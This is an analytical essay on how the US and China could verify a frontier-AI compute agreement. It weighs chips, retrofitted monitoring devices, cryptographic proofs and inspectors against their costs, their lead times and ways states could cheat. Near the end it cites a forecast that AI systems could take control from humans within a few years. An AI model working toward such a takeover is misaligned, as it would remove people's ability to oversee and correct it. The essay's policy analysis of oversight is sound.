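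Chinese companies make some of the components for commercial reasons. The developer of the Kimi models offers Vendor Verifier, which helps users check whether another company is running a Kimi model correctly. Cankaya notes that this works only for models whose weights are public, because the user needs a local copy for comparison. A state would not publish the weights of a model it wanted to protect. DeepSeek's software for getting identical results from repeated runs could be more useful, because exact recomputation depends on getting identical results.

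AI verification has no equivalent of the Group of Scientific Experts, where seismologists from both sides of the Cold War tested a shared monitoring system. If Chinese engineers first saw an American-built tap when negotiations began, they would need time to take it apart, attack it and perhaps design their own. None of the published lead times includes this work.

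## Should cryptography, hardware or institutions come first?

The field has barely 50 people and a few small budgets, so it cannot build every tool at once, and its members disagree about where to start. One group would build security into new AI chips. A second would put separate devices around the chips, so that nobody has to trust the chips themselves. A third prefers cryptographic proofs, a fourth prefers inspectors backed by an agency, and a fifth would pursue several methods at once.

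### The case for each

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that security features built into new chips would give the clearest view of what a chip did. A chip could also slow itself down unless it regularly received a signed confirmation that its owner was complying, so a hidden cluster of such chips would soon become useless. The most detailed plan for this kind of hardware is Petrie and Aarne's FlexHEG, though some versions would sit beside the chip rather than inside it. Baker and colleagues would not start with built-in features, because they expect them to have flaws that nobody can repair unless there is a major effort to prevent this. They suggest that secure chips could follow once states are using simpler methods.

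Cankaya and most participants in the Berkeley workshop would start with devices fitted around existing chips. A chip that both runs AI and reports on it must trade speed against security, and its maker earns more by favouring speed. A separate device avoids that conflict and works with chips already installed. Harack and colleagues use the same idea in one of their main schemes, which combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres with a mutually verified data centre for confidential checks.

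Cryptographic proof requires the least trust, because the verifier can check the result on its own computer. Anthropic and Attestable are developing proofs of inference, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have proposed a way to prove training. The approach also has support in China. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay by Dong published by Tsinghua University, argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Engineers in either country can examine a published proof system line by line, which they cannot do with an Nvidia chip. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly argues that privacy-preserving computation could let the United States and China check each other's compliance without revealing their secrets. But the training proposal also needs network taps, so choosing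 proofs would not entirely avoid the hardware problem.

Supporters of inspectors, whistleblowers and a standing agency can point out that these could begin work within a year. Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with verification at its centre because the members would not trust each other. There is also a good argument that every technical method eventually needs an institution, because somebody must have the authority to choose a response when a check gives an ambiguous result. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could then ask for clarification, investigate, demand closer access, ask for chips to be paused, or impose a partial penalty.

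It is less clear which institution is needed. Panda and McKeon (2026) argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* that AI researchers mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Under an arms-control treaty, states check each other against limits they have negotiated. A compute limit between two rivals looks more like arms control, which weakens the case for copying the IAEA as a whole.

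Baker and colleagues prefer a portfolio of methods, and so does the engineering firm Amodo, which wants many teams to build systems for different claims and calls the goal "radical optionality". Nobody knows which methods will withstand attack, so relying on only one would be reckless. But if the field's 50 people split evenly among five approaches, a project that would take all of them four years would take a team of ten 20 years. The field would need to be several times larger for a portfolio to make sense, so for now it has to put some methods ahead of others.

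### A list that Chinese and Western authors share

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that convenes Chinese and Western AI scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). Its twelve authors include Lu Chuanying, Wang Dong, Jeffrey Ding and Sören Mindermann. They start by asking how a broad aim can become a concrete claim that somebody can check. They then discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they describe as complementary approaches.

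These names fit the positions above fairly well, if oversight means inspectors and auditors, proof means cryptography, and infrastructure means data centre hardware. So the paper is closer to the portfolio view than to relying on any single method. It also says that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and talks with governments and industry.

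Its most useful contribution to the question of order may be its attention to "mutually trusted R&D". Both countries need confidence in how a tool was developed, as well as in the finished tool. American and Chinese teams could each build a network tap to a common specification, exchange samples, and try to break the other team's version. This would take longer than having one firm build the tap, but it could save the time Chinese engineers would otherwise need to examine an American device during negotiations. The official US–China dialogue that IFP wants to use for verification could host this work.

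The paper is also some evidence against the impression from the Berkeley workshop that mainland China has essentially no community working on treaty verification. It doesn't show that anyone there is building verification tools, and it commits neither government to anything.

### Four tests

The table compares the four methods and omits the portfolio because it combines them. The dates are the published lead times, which assume strong political support.

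| Starting point | First use | Strength against a state | Secrets exposed | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | 2–8 years | Unproven, and the state holds the chips | Few, unless the supplier has hidden a back door | Every chip of that design may share the flaw |
| Retrofitted devices | 1–3 years, but up to 6 for the trusted cluster | Unproven, though both sides can inspect and guard the parts | Hashes and pass-or-fail results | The parties replace the device |
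| Cryptographic proof | Prototypes for inference now; about 3 years to a prototype for training | Strong for declared work only | Very few, though sometimes the model's architecture | The parties update the software, but earlier forged proofs looked genuine |
| Inspectors and informants | Under 1 year | Good against large projects, weak against small ones | Few if they count chips, many if they read code | A refused visit is obvious; a silent informant is not |

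The evidence on chip security is discouraging. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with an update, so the number alone does not show that the features are useless. But chip companies rarely pay outsiders more than $100,000 for finding even a critical hardware flaw, and a state that wanted to evade a treaty could easily outbid them.

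The two hardware approaches differ more clearly in the cost of failure than in strength. If a flaw lies in a chip's permanent circuits, owners may have to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million frontier chips would cost about $600 billion. Retrofitting the world's roughly 2.5 million AI servers with a new device, at the $2,500 to $5,000 each assumed earlier, would cost $6 billion to $13 billion. Any early design will probably contain mistakes, so this difference in cost is a strong reason to try retrofits before building a design into a whole generation of chips.

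Another advantage of inspections is that a state's refusal to admit inspectors serves as a warning, whereas a forged chip report or proof gives none. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. A state that turned inspectors away would then have broken the agreement even if nobody ever learned what was in the building.

### An agreement in one year, three or eight

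Which method deserves priority also depends on when governments want an agreement. As a rough comparison, suppose that serious work starts now and that every date within a published range is equally likely. A retrofit takes one to three years and the trusted cluster it depends on takes one to six, so the chance that both are ready within three years is

1 × (3 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 40 per cent.

The figures in brackets show what happens if everything takes twice as long, which may be more realistic for such a small field.

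| Bet | Ready in 1 year | Ready in 3 years | Ready in 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, registries and informants | 100% (50%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Retrofitted devices and a trusted cluster | 0% (0%) | 40% (3%) | 100% (60%) |
| More secure chips, if they take 2–5 years | 0% (0%) | 33% (0%) | 100% (67%) |
| Operation counters in new chips, if they take 5.5–8 years | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

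Proofs of training are estimated to be about three years from a prototype, with no published range. They could help an agreement eight years from now, but probably not one three years from now.

Of the three, only work on institutions would help with an agreement in one year. A full treaty that soon looks unlikely. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A disaster could change that, and Baker and colleagues point to the rapid cooperation after the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September. States might also choose something easier than a limit. Daley considers an agreement under which each side could still carry out large training runs but would declare them in advance and let the other monitor them. Harack and colleagues think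 states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project.

Institutions still need preparation, and neither the US nor China has done much of it. According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, the main US agency for testing AI has $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. IFP wants at least $84 million for the US agency. China has broad powers over its technology companies but divides AI oversight among several ministries and agencies and has no specialised testing body. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that existing rules in the US, China and the EU require developers to report on themselves, which does not replace outside checks.

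Some institutional work needs no government. Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses and rated a public database of news, patents, shipping records and company announcements among the easiest to copy for AI. The IAEA updates its version twice a day, and its analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day tidying the entries. A similar database for AI could give the first inspectors a list of places to visit, though it would not prove a violation.

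If the agreement comes in three years, retrofits are the most promising technical option, but their success depends on the trusted cluster. In this model, cutting the cluster's longest lead time from six years to four would raise the chance of success from 40 to 67 per cent. Improving the taps would not raise it, because they are already certain to be ready. Nobody has explicitly funded a cluster for use between rival states, so the next large grant would probably do most good there.

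An agreement in eight years would give new chips and proofs time to mature, provided that work on the chips starts soon. If chipmakers waited two years, the chance of having operation counters in time would fall from 100 to 20 per cent, even on the optimistic dates. Retrofits would still be ready. Much of the argument about what should "come first" is therefore about two different things, what to use first and what to start developing first. Inspectors should be used first, but chip designers need to start early because their work will be ready last.

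### One hidden stockpile

A verification portfolio protects an agreement only if its layers fail for different reasons. The six layers are less independent than they look, because most of the technical ones need a complete list of chips. Chip logs, network taps, power sensors and sampled proofs can all work perfectly at the declared site while a state trains its model on unregistered chips elsewhere.

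Suppose that chip logs, taps and power sensors would each miss an illicit run at a declared site one time in five. If their failures are independent, all three miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the state has a large enough hidden stockpile and uses that instead. The overall chance of missing the run becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 10.7 per cent.

Two more instruments of the same quality at the declared site would only reduce this to 10.0 per cent. An intelligence agency or informant that found such stockpiles half the time would reduce it to 5.7 per cent. A stockpile of about 10,000 H100s would be large enough.

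Baker and colleagues do include ways to find hidden chips. Verifiers could follow random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction. Chips that need regular confirmation of compliance would also stop being useful in a secret cluster, though H100s already in a warehouse don't have this requirement. Baker and colleagues accept that chips with the requirement are only a partial backup for other layers, because somebody first has to find the factories and perhaps the older clusters by less technical means.

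Other events can also defeat several methods together.

| Event | Methods it defeats | Methods that may still work |
|---|---|---|
| A stockpile missing from the registry | Chip logs, taps, power sensors, proofs | Informants, intelligence, factory records |
| A compromised trusted cluster | Recomputation, analysis of tap and sensor data | Proofs, chip counts, informants |
| A project staffed only by loyal people | Whistleblowing, interviews, some intelligence | Chip tracking, instruments at known sites |
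| The state expels the verifiers | Inspections, taps, power sensors, interviews | Satellites, intelligence, chips that need outside approval |

The number of layers is therefore a poor measure of an agreement's strength. Three methods with different weaknesses would be better than six that depend on the registry. The IAEA is a sensible model because it compares a state's reports with inspectors' findings and with what other people publish. A source the state did not write can then reveal an error in the state's list. For AI, this is a reason to spend part of any hardware budget on chip tracking, which few current projects do.

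### Evidence and political judgement

Some of the disagreement is about facts that experiments could help settle, such as how fast the computing needed for proofs will fall. FlashProve uses about 72 times as much computing as ordinary inference. To prove every request with only 10 per cent extra computing, researchers would have to make proofs use 720 times less. That would take nine and a half years if the computing needed halved annually, but under three if it fell tenfold each year. Complete proofs of training multiply computing by about 500,000, so reaching the same target would take 22 years at the slower rate and almost seven at the faster. Somebody who expects the faster rate can reasonably put proofs ahead of new chips. Repeated measurements of one model on one kind of hardware would show which rate is closer to the truth, and would be cheap to make.

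Well-funded attacks on existing chips could show how long a state would need to extract their keys. Better sales records would reduce uncertainty about hidden stockpiles, though a determined state could still leave some chips out of them.

No experiment can establish whether governments would admit inspectors, and the recent evidence from nuclear arms control is mixed. Fakti.bg's *Trump Open to Nuclear Inspections in the US, Russia and China* reports that Trump thought inspections were possible as part of an agreement to cut nuclear weapons. China denied reports that it had discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear facilities. New START expired in February 2026, and the three countries have no inspection arrangement to replace it. Devices that work with few visits are more urgent for anyone who expects governments to refuse foreign inspectors than for anyone who thinks a crisis would persuade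 them to accept inspections.

Political and technical claims are often made together. David Sacks, for example, has objected that the United States can neither trust China nor check on it. A successful trial could show that checking is possible, at least at declared sites. It would not address his fear, reported by the Associated Press, that an agreement would give China the advantage.

Panda and McKeon think politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification and will probably be the main obstacle to AI verification too. The choice of technology still matters, because a method that reveals less may be easier for a government to accept. Daley warns that better analysis also extracts more secrets, so engineers would need to measure what a device could reveal to a rival as carefully as what it could detect.

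## Is it wise to build verification before any agreement exists?

In a letter of 28 July 2026, staff at leading AI companies asked Washington to support work on tools for a slowdown that no government was negotiating. The letter had 1,134 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that by the next day the letter had 1,224 signatures and had been endorsed by both OpenAI and Anthropic. By a rough count, the signatories included almost 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff but only about 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

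The letter calls for an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. It does not call for a slowdown now, which made it easier to sign, and it commits no company to anything.

Governments have moved more cautiously. In September Trump and Xi agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and had agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The channel was still not operating in mid-November (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord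 ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes the two leaders' understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

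In Shenzhen Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). On 22 September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passed agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

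Anyone who builds verification tools now is therefore preparing for an agreement that Washington says it does not want. Congress is unlikely to force a change in that position soon. The Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

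### Deals that fail for want of a check

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer the best theoretical reason to build early. They argue that rivals keep paying for weapons, even though both would save money by agreeing to have fewer, because the monitoring needed to confirm compliance may also reveal enough to endanger the state being monitored.

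Let *c* be the least openness that would let a rival detect cheating in time, and *s* the most openness that a state can safely allow. An agreement is possible only if

*c* ≤ *s*.

In the running example, counting chips is safe but doesn't confirm enough. Reading all the code does, but it exposes too much. With only those two methods, the states could not agree on the limit even if both wanted it. A trusted cluster that released only a pass or fail result would lower *c*, perhaps enough to make the agreement possible.

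Coe and Vaynman find this tradeoff in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, great-power rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. Shih and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI and suggest that verification could make more cooperation possible between China and the United States.

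Satellites are an encouraging precedent. The first American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on spy satellites that each country had developed for its own purposes. Negotiators could discuss a limit on missile launchers because both sides could already count them from space.

However, the theory does not show that better tools will make states want an agreement, because it explains only why states that already want one fail to reach it. The long delay over nuclear testing suggests that better tools often won't change what states want. New tools can also lower *s* if they extract more secrets from the same records, as Daley warns.

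### Uses that need no treaty

Early work on verification would be easier to justify if it were useful even without an agreement. Fist, Khan and colleagues use this as one of their policy tests in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress. They say a policy should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks turn out to be unlikely. Verification passes that test in at least three areas.

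With verification tools, regulators could check a company's claims about its training data without taking a copy of the data. Outside evaluators can usually only ask a model questions today, but Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that confidential computing would let developers safely give them much deeper access. He also expects companies to save money by using one set of tools to show compliance with industry standards, domestic law and international agreements.

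Customers could use verification to confirm which model had answered them, or that a foreign service had not kept their data. This matters most to countries that import AI and cannot inspect the data centres they depend on.

Verification could also make export controls more precise. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to whole countries because it cannot see what buyers do with them. Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how the chips are used could replace some of these bans, which would let American companies sell more. Governments also want better enforcement. In November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology.

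These uses would give engineers practice and income, but they would not produce everything a treaty needs. Harack thinks confidential computing is good enough for commercial models but probably not for state secrets. Export control also creates a political problem, because China is the main country the controls are meant to restrict.

### What happened to Nvidia in 2025

In May 2025 American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, the tracking bill described earlier. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "back doors" in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited the lawmakers' demands, along with claims by American AI experts that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either function.

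Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on 5 August in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in shutdown function would be a permanent flaw for hackers to exploit. His example was the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption device with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers soon found weaknesses in it. He did not object to optional monitoring software that the owner controls.

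The episode is a warning to verification researchers because public discussion of what chips could do was enough to make a rival government suspicious of chips already on sale. That distrust has continued. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, notes that Chinese state media have accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. If Chinese officials first encounter location checks and network taps as export controls, they will find it harder to accept them under a treaty.

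A remote shutdown function would be dangerous whoever controlled it. At the price assumed earlier, the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips cost about $600 billion. Spread over five years, that is $10 billion a month. An attacker who shut down every chip for a month would waste that amount and cut off hospitals, banks and armies from the services that run on the chips.

A device that only verifies need not carry this risk. Baker and colleagues advise caution with mechanisms that also serve as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A physical limit would be more convincing than an approval rule. For example, a glass splitter that copies light from a cable has no switch to stop the traffic, whereas a software update might add that ability to a programmable device.

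Protecting people from surveillance requires a different safeguard. An agreement should set a maximum time for keeping records as well as a minimum. Recomputation requires the state to keep prompts and replies until the verifier has chosen its sample. At the 100 million requests a day assumed earlier, a site that kept everything for a year would hold 36.5 billion requests, which a police force would be very tempted to search. If the verifier drew a 1 per cent sample every day, the site could delete the other 99 million requests the next day.

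### Who would control the tools?

Some critics of the July letter fear that any mechanism for slowing AI could lead to "international tyranny". Thezvi mostly dismisses this objection, but it deserves a better answer. A government that can see and approve every large training run could favour loyal companies or forbid models that its opponents find useful. Two governments that verified each other could also agree to keep everyone else out.

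Governments already have some of this power, even without special chips. According to Fortune (2026), the Trump administration spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models with few rules and little transparency, and export controls led to the complete suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. Verification equipment would extend this power to chips in other countries and make it more precise.

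Baker and colleagues would limit verification to large-scale work, leaving universities and small companies alone. Fist and colleagues warn against regulation that concentrates power in a few companies. Both safeguards are sensible, but they depend on governments continuing to respect them, and a scale limit written into software is easy to lower. Leaving smaller sites without the equipment is safer, because a government that wanted to monitor them would first have to install it in public view.

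### Secrets and cheats

Verification tools could leak the secrets they are meant to protect. Harack replies that people remember what they see, while both sides can inspect a program line by line and confirm that it keeps only the result. This is a good argument for replacing some human inspection with software, but it is weaker for the hardware it runs on, which may contain functions that nobody has found. Early trials should therefore use commercial models or invented secrets, so that a leak would do limited damage.

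Published designs could also help states to cheat. Cryptographers usually deal with this problem by following Auguste Kerckhoffs, who advised armies in 1883 to choose ciphers that would stay secure even if the enemy had the design. Designers of verification devices for an AI treaty have an even simpler reason to follow his advice, because a state will not allow a device into its data centres until its own engineers have studied it. The verifier can still keep some things secret, such as which randomly chosen records it will re-run. Researchers can also delay publishing a new way to cheat until somebody has fixed the weakness it exploits.

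Openness does, however, give a state that plans to cheat more time. If governments announced that a chip registry would open in three years, the state could start stockpiling chips immediately. A stockpile of 10,000 H100s would be enough to break the limit in under eight months and would cost about $310 million. Starting to keep reliable sales records before the public debate about a registry gets far would help more than greater secrecy about the design of network taps, which would not prevent stockpiling.

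### False comfort and endless preparation

A weak check can be worse than none if officials believe in it. Suppose that they think there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is cheating, and a check that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the check misses half of all violations, the chance of cheating falls only to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11 per cent.

If they wrongly believe it misses only 5 per cent, they will put the chance at 1.2 per cent, about a ninth of the true figure. They may then cut back the intelligence work that would have found the violation.

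This is an argument for testing early, since officials can learn a check's true miss rate only from people who try to defeat it. Even a well-tested check could give another kind of false comfort, because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a state could prove beyond doubt that it had used fewer than a certain number of operations and still have produced a dangerous model. The experts who choose the limit have to show that it addresses the danger, since no verification device can.

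The opposite worry is that governments will use unfinished tools as a reason to wait. Some opponents of a nuclear test ban valued the buried-cable method because it gave them such a reason. The July letter allows the same tactic, since a company can support research on pacing while training its next model as fast as it can.

Delay would be very dangerous if Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, is right. He sees a high risk that AI systems will take control from humans within three years, and some risk within six to twelve months, though he admits that no model can produce a reliable probability. On his view, waiting up to six years for a trusted cluster would make little sense. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, before the institutions for a later slowdown exist.

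Governments can develop better verification tools without making them a condition for an agreement. They could agree that an early, modest limit would rely on inspectors and chip counts, and set dates for adding other checks. Officials who wanted to delay could still argue about those dates, but they could no longer claim that any limit had to wait until the research was finished.

### A laboratory, one site or every data centre

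Most of these harms depend on how far the work goes.

| Stage | Main benefit | Main danger | How easily can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Finding out which methods fail | Helping cheats, or alarming a rival | They can stop, but published ideas remain |
| Pilots | Tested equipment and trained staff | A leak at one site, or a flattering result | They can remove the equipment |
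| Installation everywhere | Monitoring soon after an agreement | Mass surveillance, shutdowns, or one flaw in every device | Slowly, and hardly at all for features inside chips |

There is a strong case for research and pilots even if an agreement seems unlikely to follow. Research can't be used to monitor anyone, and a pilot can be used to monitor only the site that hosts it. Both can include critics and foreign engineers, which would reduce the suspicion that damaged Nvidia's business in China.

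Installing verification in every data centre is a different decision, and it could be far-reaching. In an October 2026 working paper, more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models, and for perhaps ten years make only chips that run existing ones. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that these "inference-only" chips could not perform certain operations that training needs. Makers could also configure them to run only approved models.

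Such chips would make cheating much harder, because a state could not secretly return them to training. But the restriction would be permanent, so if the governments later decided that the pause was a mistake, they would own millions of chips that could not do the work they wanted. If the chips ran only approved models, whoever gave the approval would have lasting control over how people used AI. It would be unwise to deploy them widely before an agreement had settled who gives approval and how a country could appeal.

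### When does early work pay?

The judgement depends mainly on three things: the chance that governments will seek an agreement, the time that early work would save, and the harm if somebody misuses the tools. Let *p* be the chance of an agreement, *t* the number of months saved, and *v* the value of having the agreement a month sooner. Let *c* now stand for the cost of the early work and *h* for the expected harm from misuse. Building early is worthwhile if

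*p* × *t* × *v* > (1 − *p*) × *c* + *h*.

The cost is multiplied by 1 − *p* because early spending is wasted only if no agreement comes. Governments that reach an agreement would have to pay for the tools anyway.

In the retrofit schedule described earlier, design, pilots and red-teaming take the first 20 months, and manufacture and installation take the other 12. Suppose the first stage costs $200 million and the second costs $10 billion for all the world's AI servers. The table, which leaves out misuse, shows how much each month saved would have to be worth to cover the cost of each stage.

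| Early work | If an agreement has a 10% chance | If it has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Research and pilots | $90 million a month | $2.5 million a month |
| Installation everywhere | $7.5 billion a month | $210 million a month |

Research and pilots are cheap enough to be worth funding even if the chance of an agreement is only 10 per cent. The $90 million is about 3 per cent of the price of the chips at the example site. Installation looks like poor value at a 10 per cent chance but reasonable value at 80, so it makes sense to start with research and pilots and leave installation until serious negotiations are under way. The costs are rough guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to reverse this order.

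The time saved is less certain, because governments can also build while they talk. Negotiators took 32 months to agree on the comprehensive test ban of 1996, as long as the whole retrofit schedule. If talks about AI took that long and engineers started on the first day, earlier work on the retrofit would save no time. But negotiators finished the 1963 test ban in 12 days. If a disaster produced an AI agreement that quickly, its members would wait almost the full 32 months for the equipment, or 12 months if the research and pilots were already complete. Early work is therefore most valuable for an agreement made in a hurry. It would also help after slow talks if the trusted cluster took six years.

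Work on verification could also change the chance of an agreement. A successful trial could raise it, if Coe and Vaynman are right about what holds states back, but the dispute over the H20 suggests that a clumsy programme could lower it. This is another reason to prefer joint research with Chinese engineers to a finished American product.

People will disagree most about *h*. On almost any view, it is small for research. For installation, someone who sees a 1 per cent chance that the equipment would help a government hold power permanently could reasonably put *h* far above $10 billion. Someone who shares Christiano's fears would put *v* higher still. Engineers can reduce *h* by building devices that cannot stop a chip, store customers' data or accept new rules from one government alone, and a pilot is the right place to test whether they have succeeded.
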